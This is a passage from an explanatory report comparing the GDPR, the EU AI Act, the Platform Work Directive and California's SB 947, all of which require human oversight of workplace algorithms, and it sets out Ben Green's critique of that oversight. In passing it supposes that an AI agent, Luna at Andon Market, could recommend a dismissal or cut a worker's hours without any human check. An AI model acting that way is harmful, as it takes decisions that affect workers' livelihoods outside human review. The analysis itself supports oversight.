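This wording excludes some software that allocates work. Software that gives an order to the nearest rider uses the rider's location, which is probably neither behaviour nor a trait, whereas software that favours riders with good records allocates work by their behaviour. A warehouse program that only plans walking routes is probably not high-risk either, but it becomes so if it uses AI to compare how fast people work. Outside employment, the list includes some systems designed solely to rank, such as those that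 set priorities for sending out emergency services or treating emergency patients.

The Act generally does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Foodinho's rider score in Florence combined five measures using fixed weights. If managers set those weights by hand, the score may fall outside the Act, although the same weights would affect riders in the same way if software had learned them. Social Europe makes the general point that the Act does not cover every tool for managing workers.

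The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that ranks people usually does profile them, so it usually wouldn't qualify, even if a vendor describes the ranking as preparatory.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

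These rules make oversight possible but do not require a person to approve every result, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, is enough for most uses. The exception is identifying people from biometric data such as faces, where *Article 14* requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

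The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says human oversight may matter most while a system is operating, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But nobody looks at cases at the bottom of a queue, so nobody can step in. An overseer could only monitor the ranking as a whole, for example by checking samples or comparing how different groups fare.

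The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to give reviewers enough information to challenge a result, and to record and analyse overrides. It is less clear how a regulator would establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that an overseer has a stop button, but would need an experiment to show that she would press it at the right time.

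Employers don't yet have to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, directly regulates software that manages people. It covers delivery and taxi apps as well as platforms for cleaning, care and translation. Its best-known rule is a presumption that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work, but its rules on algorithms also protect those who are genuinely self-employed.

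Article 10 requires a person to make any decision that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or that does equivalent harm. Dnews, a Greek news site, explains that platforms must also employ enough trained staff to supervise their systems. These staff must have the power to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection is sensible, since the acting chair at NEH had reason to doubt that he could overrule DOGE and stay in favour.

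Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision that software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, including a blocked account or a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

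The directive regulates decisions about access to assignments and working time, including how they are allocated, so a Foodinho rider who finds no good hours left could ask why. However, nobody has to approve the allocation in advance, and she has to suspect that something is wrong before she asks.

Article 10 partly makes up for this. It requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it where necessary. An evaluation of all riders could show whether the score disadvantages parents of small children, which one rider cannot tell from her own hours.

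### Four countries out of 27

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and several, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had adopted parts of the directive.

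According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), eight countries had not published a draft by late November. Germany was one of them, and its labour ministry told the German press agency that ministries were still coordinating and that a draft would follow soon (dpa-AFX, *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer*, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

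The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country passes its own law. A rider in Milan can now demand that a person decide whether to close her account, while a rider in Berlin must still rely mainly on the GDPR and would have to argue about what "solely" means.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in implementing the directive. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, as it did with its sustainability laws earlier in 2026.

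### California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to private and public employers. In the press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first such law in the United States.

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. Under the bill, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on such a system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can also ask for a description of her data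 that the system used.

The duty to corroborate is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the data from which the software produced its output instead of personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. If a warehouse worker's rate falls because she cleared a fallen pallet, the law allows a reviewer to check only the scanner data, find the same low rate and corroborate it. The reviewer may also ask the supervisor, and could then reject the figure as misleading.

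It also leaves "primarily" undefined, so employers might claim that software played only a minor part. But once someone shows in a lawsuit or official proceeding that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

The law would probably apply to a dismissal like the one Luna recommended at Andon Market. Staff at Andon Labs could have corroborated the recommendation with the employee's record of late arrivals. From July 2027 they would also have to send the employee a notice.

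Under the law, the same agent could cut another employee's hours from thirty a week to five without any human check, as long as this was ordinary scheduling and not a punishment. For scheduling and other uses, SB 947 only prohibits certain abuses. For example, employers may not use software to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

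### Gig workers and penalties

The National Law Review writes that SB 947 has a "specific carveout for gig workers". The final text does not name gig workers, but it protects only employees, and California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors. An earlier version described by Mondaq covered both employees and contractors. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account. A person whom a company wrongly labels a contractor might still claim protection, because the law defines employment broadly. That definition does not help drivers who are contractors under state law, although they may be the workers whom software manages most directly.

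Legislators also removed employees' own right to sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. According to the National Law Review, employees may sue on the state's behalf to collect penalties, but cannot recover lost wages or compensation for distress. A federal bill that is unlikely to pass would allow penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated violations.

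Suppose an employer dismisses people without the required review, and the state discovers one case in 20. If each dismissal counts as one violation, the average penalty is $25 per dismissal, probably less than the cost of an hour of a manager's time. An employer that considers only the fine would therefore save money by skipping the review, but courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may deter large employers more than the penalty does.

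### The four laws side by side

| Law | What triggers it | What the person must do | Does it reach ranking and allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Intervene on request, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Possibly, if a score largely determines a significant outcome |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | AI intended for a use on the high-risk list | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it | Yes, for tasks allocated by behaviour or traits and for some emergency services |
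| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 (due December 2026) | A platform's use of software to monitor workers or decide about them | Decide on restricting or closing accounts, and explain and review other decisions on request | Yes, but only after the event and in regular evaluations |
| California's SB 947 (from July 2027) | Reliance on software to discipline or dismiss an employee | Corroborate the output if the employer relied primarily on it | No, apart from bans on certain abuses |

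### The planned Quality Jobs Act

A shop assistant in France whose hours depend on a simple scheduling program gets little protection from these laws. She doesn't work for a platform, the program may not count as AI, and one bad rota may not affect her significantly enough to trigger the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* reports that the European Commission regards the present rules as fragmented.

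The Commission plans to respond with the Quality Jobs Act, but apparently had still not proposed it in early December 2026. Castania wrote in *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* that December that the Commission was preparing to present the Act that month. The Act therefore has no text to compare with the other laws, only the outline on which the Commission consulted unions and employers between July and September.

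The Brussels Times lists five areas in that consultation: algorithmic management, workplace safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. It reports that the proposals on algorithmic management centre on making automated decisions transparent and limiting excessive monitoring. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) adds that automated decisions would need human supervision. According to Money.ro, the Commission had not decided whether to give employees an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decisions.

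The European Parliament called for stronger guarantees in a December 2025 resolution, but Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out that such a resolution creates no duties for employers. Social Europe wants the Quality Jobs Act to cover every sector and technology. It also wants employers to remain responsible for software they buy and to suspend systems that do harm. If the Commission instead limits human supervision to dismissals and discipline, the French shop assistant will have about the same protection as her Californian counterpart.

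### Employers' objections

Employers object that the duties cost money and repeat one another. In a law firm's advice to Californian companies, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), SB 947's obligations are described as "layered on top of the existing regulations". Governor Gavin Newsom sympathised with such complaints in 2025, when he vetoed SB 7, a predecessor mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He objected that SB 7 would have imposed notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools. In Europe, employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive, according to Human Rights Watch.

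These laws overlap, so a delivery company may have to explain the same rider score under the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and, eventually, the AI Act, each with its own definitions. Lawmakers have limited some of this duplication. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. In California, an employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules need not follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws, although the state's privacy regulations still apply.

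The cost of human review depends on how many decisions the law covers. In 2022 Foodinho closed or blocked accounts about 60,000 times. Spending ten minutes reviewing each case would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly six full-time jobs, which seems affordable for a company with more than 36,000 riders. Having someone approve each delivery assignment in advance would cost too much, but none of the four laws requires it.

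Some of those blocks also needed no judgement, because they depended only on whether a document had expired. Employers can reasonably ask what a person adds in such cases, beyond catching the occasional faulty record. The Platform Work Directive requires sufficient staff but sets no minimum time per decision. At 40 seconds each, Foodinho's decisions would have taken less than half of one job, so a company can avoid most of the cost of human review by rubber-stamping.

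Not all employers oppose regulation in this area. Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* quotes Robert Lisicki of the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan, who called the Commission's early account of AI and algorithmic management balanced. Polish businesses worried more about the plans for subcontracting.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that such laws can work even when organisations obey them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful.

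Green argues that all of these policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Reviewers are supposed to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding errors of their own. In the studies he surveys, people often defer to bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Reviewers catch 20% of the errors, which corrects 200 cases, but they also change 2% of the 9,000 correct decisions, which adds 180 errors. The institution can truthfully say that a person reviewed every decision, but paying people to read 10,000 files has reduced the number of errors only from 1,000 to 980.

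Green's other objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify a doubtful tool by saying that a person will have the last word, and the vendor can say that the tool only advises. If a decision turns out to be wrong, both can blame the employee who approved it, although she had little chance of noticing the mistake. UnitedHealth, whose case is still before the court, has similarly told its critics that nH Predict is only a guide.

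Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify giving it any part in the decision. If the agency relied on human oversight as a safeguard, it would also need evidence that people can provide it in that setting. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In the example above, the agency would have to measure the 20% and the 2% before launch, and would probably have to find a better safeguard or abandon the system. The proposal also works better for ranking than individual review does, because an institution can be asked to justify the cases its queue will leave unopened.

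The AI Act contains a weak version of this idea. Before public bodies first use most high-risk systems, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee the systems. But they do not have to show that the overseers catch errors, and the public has no vote on the matter.

### The defence of individual review

Defenders of individual review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person in the decision. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and supervision of the whole system serve different purposes. In her view, only individual rights fully address the concerns that software treats people without dignity and that nobody justifies a decision to the person it affects. For example, someone whose case was decided wrongly cannot learn the reason from an audit showing that the system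 is right 95% of the time.

Reviewers also do better in some settings than Green's summary of the research suggests, as the child-protection staff in Allegheny and Colorado did. Green's proposal allows for such cases, since an agency could present this kind of evidence. The disagreement is mainly about what to do when evidence is missing. Present laws let an institution go ahead with a reviewer whose effectiveness nobody has tested, while Green's rule would require it to wait for evidence.

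Approval in advance also has weaknesses. A review of the plans would not have caught the technical fault in Allegheny's tool. UnitedHealth's tool might have been approved as a planning aid before managers allegedly turned its forecasts into a target. A public hearing can also become a formality, particularly if only the agency's experts understand the proposal. Green designed his approval process for governments, and a private employer has no electorate to ask. Works councils and unions could play a similar role, but many workplaces have neither.

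Complaints from individuals can reveal such problems while a system is running. The second Foodinho investigation followed press reports about one rider's account, and the inspectors then examined how the company scored all its riders. A person who hears complaints can notice a pattern if somebody collects them and has the power to change the system. The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, because it combines review on request with regular evaluation of the whole system.

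Individual review is least useful to people at the bottom of a queue, because they have not received a refusal they could contest. Green's demand that the institution justify its ranking before using it offers them more than a right to have a person review their case.
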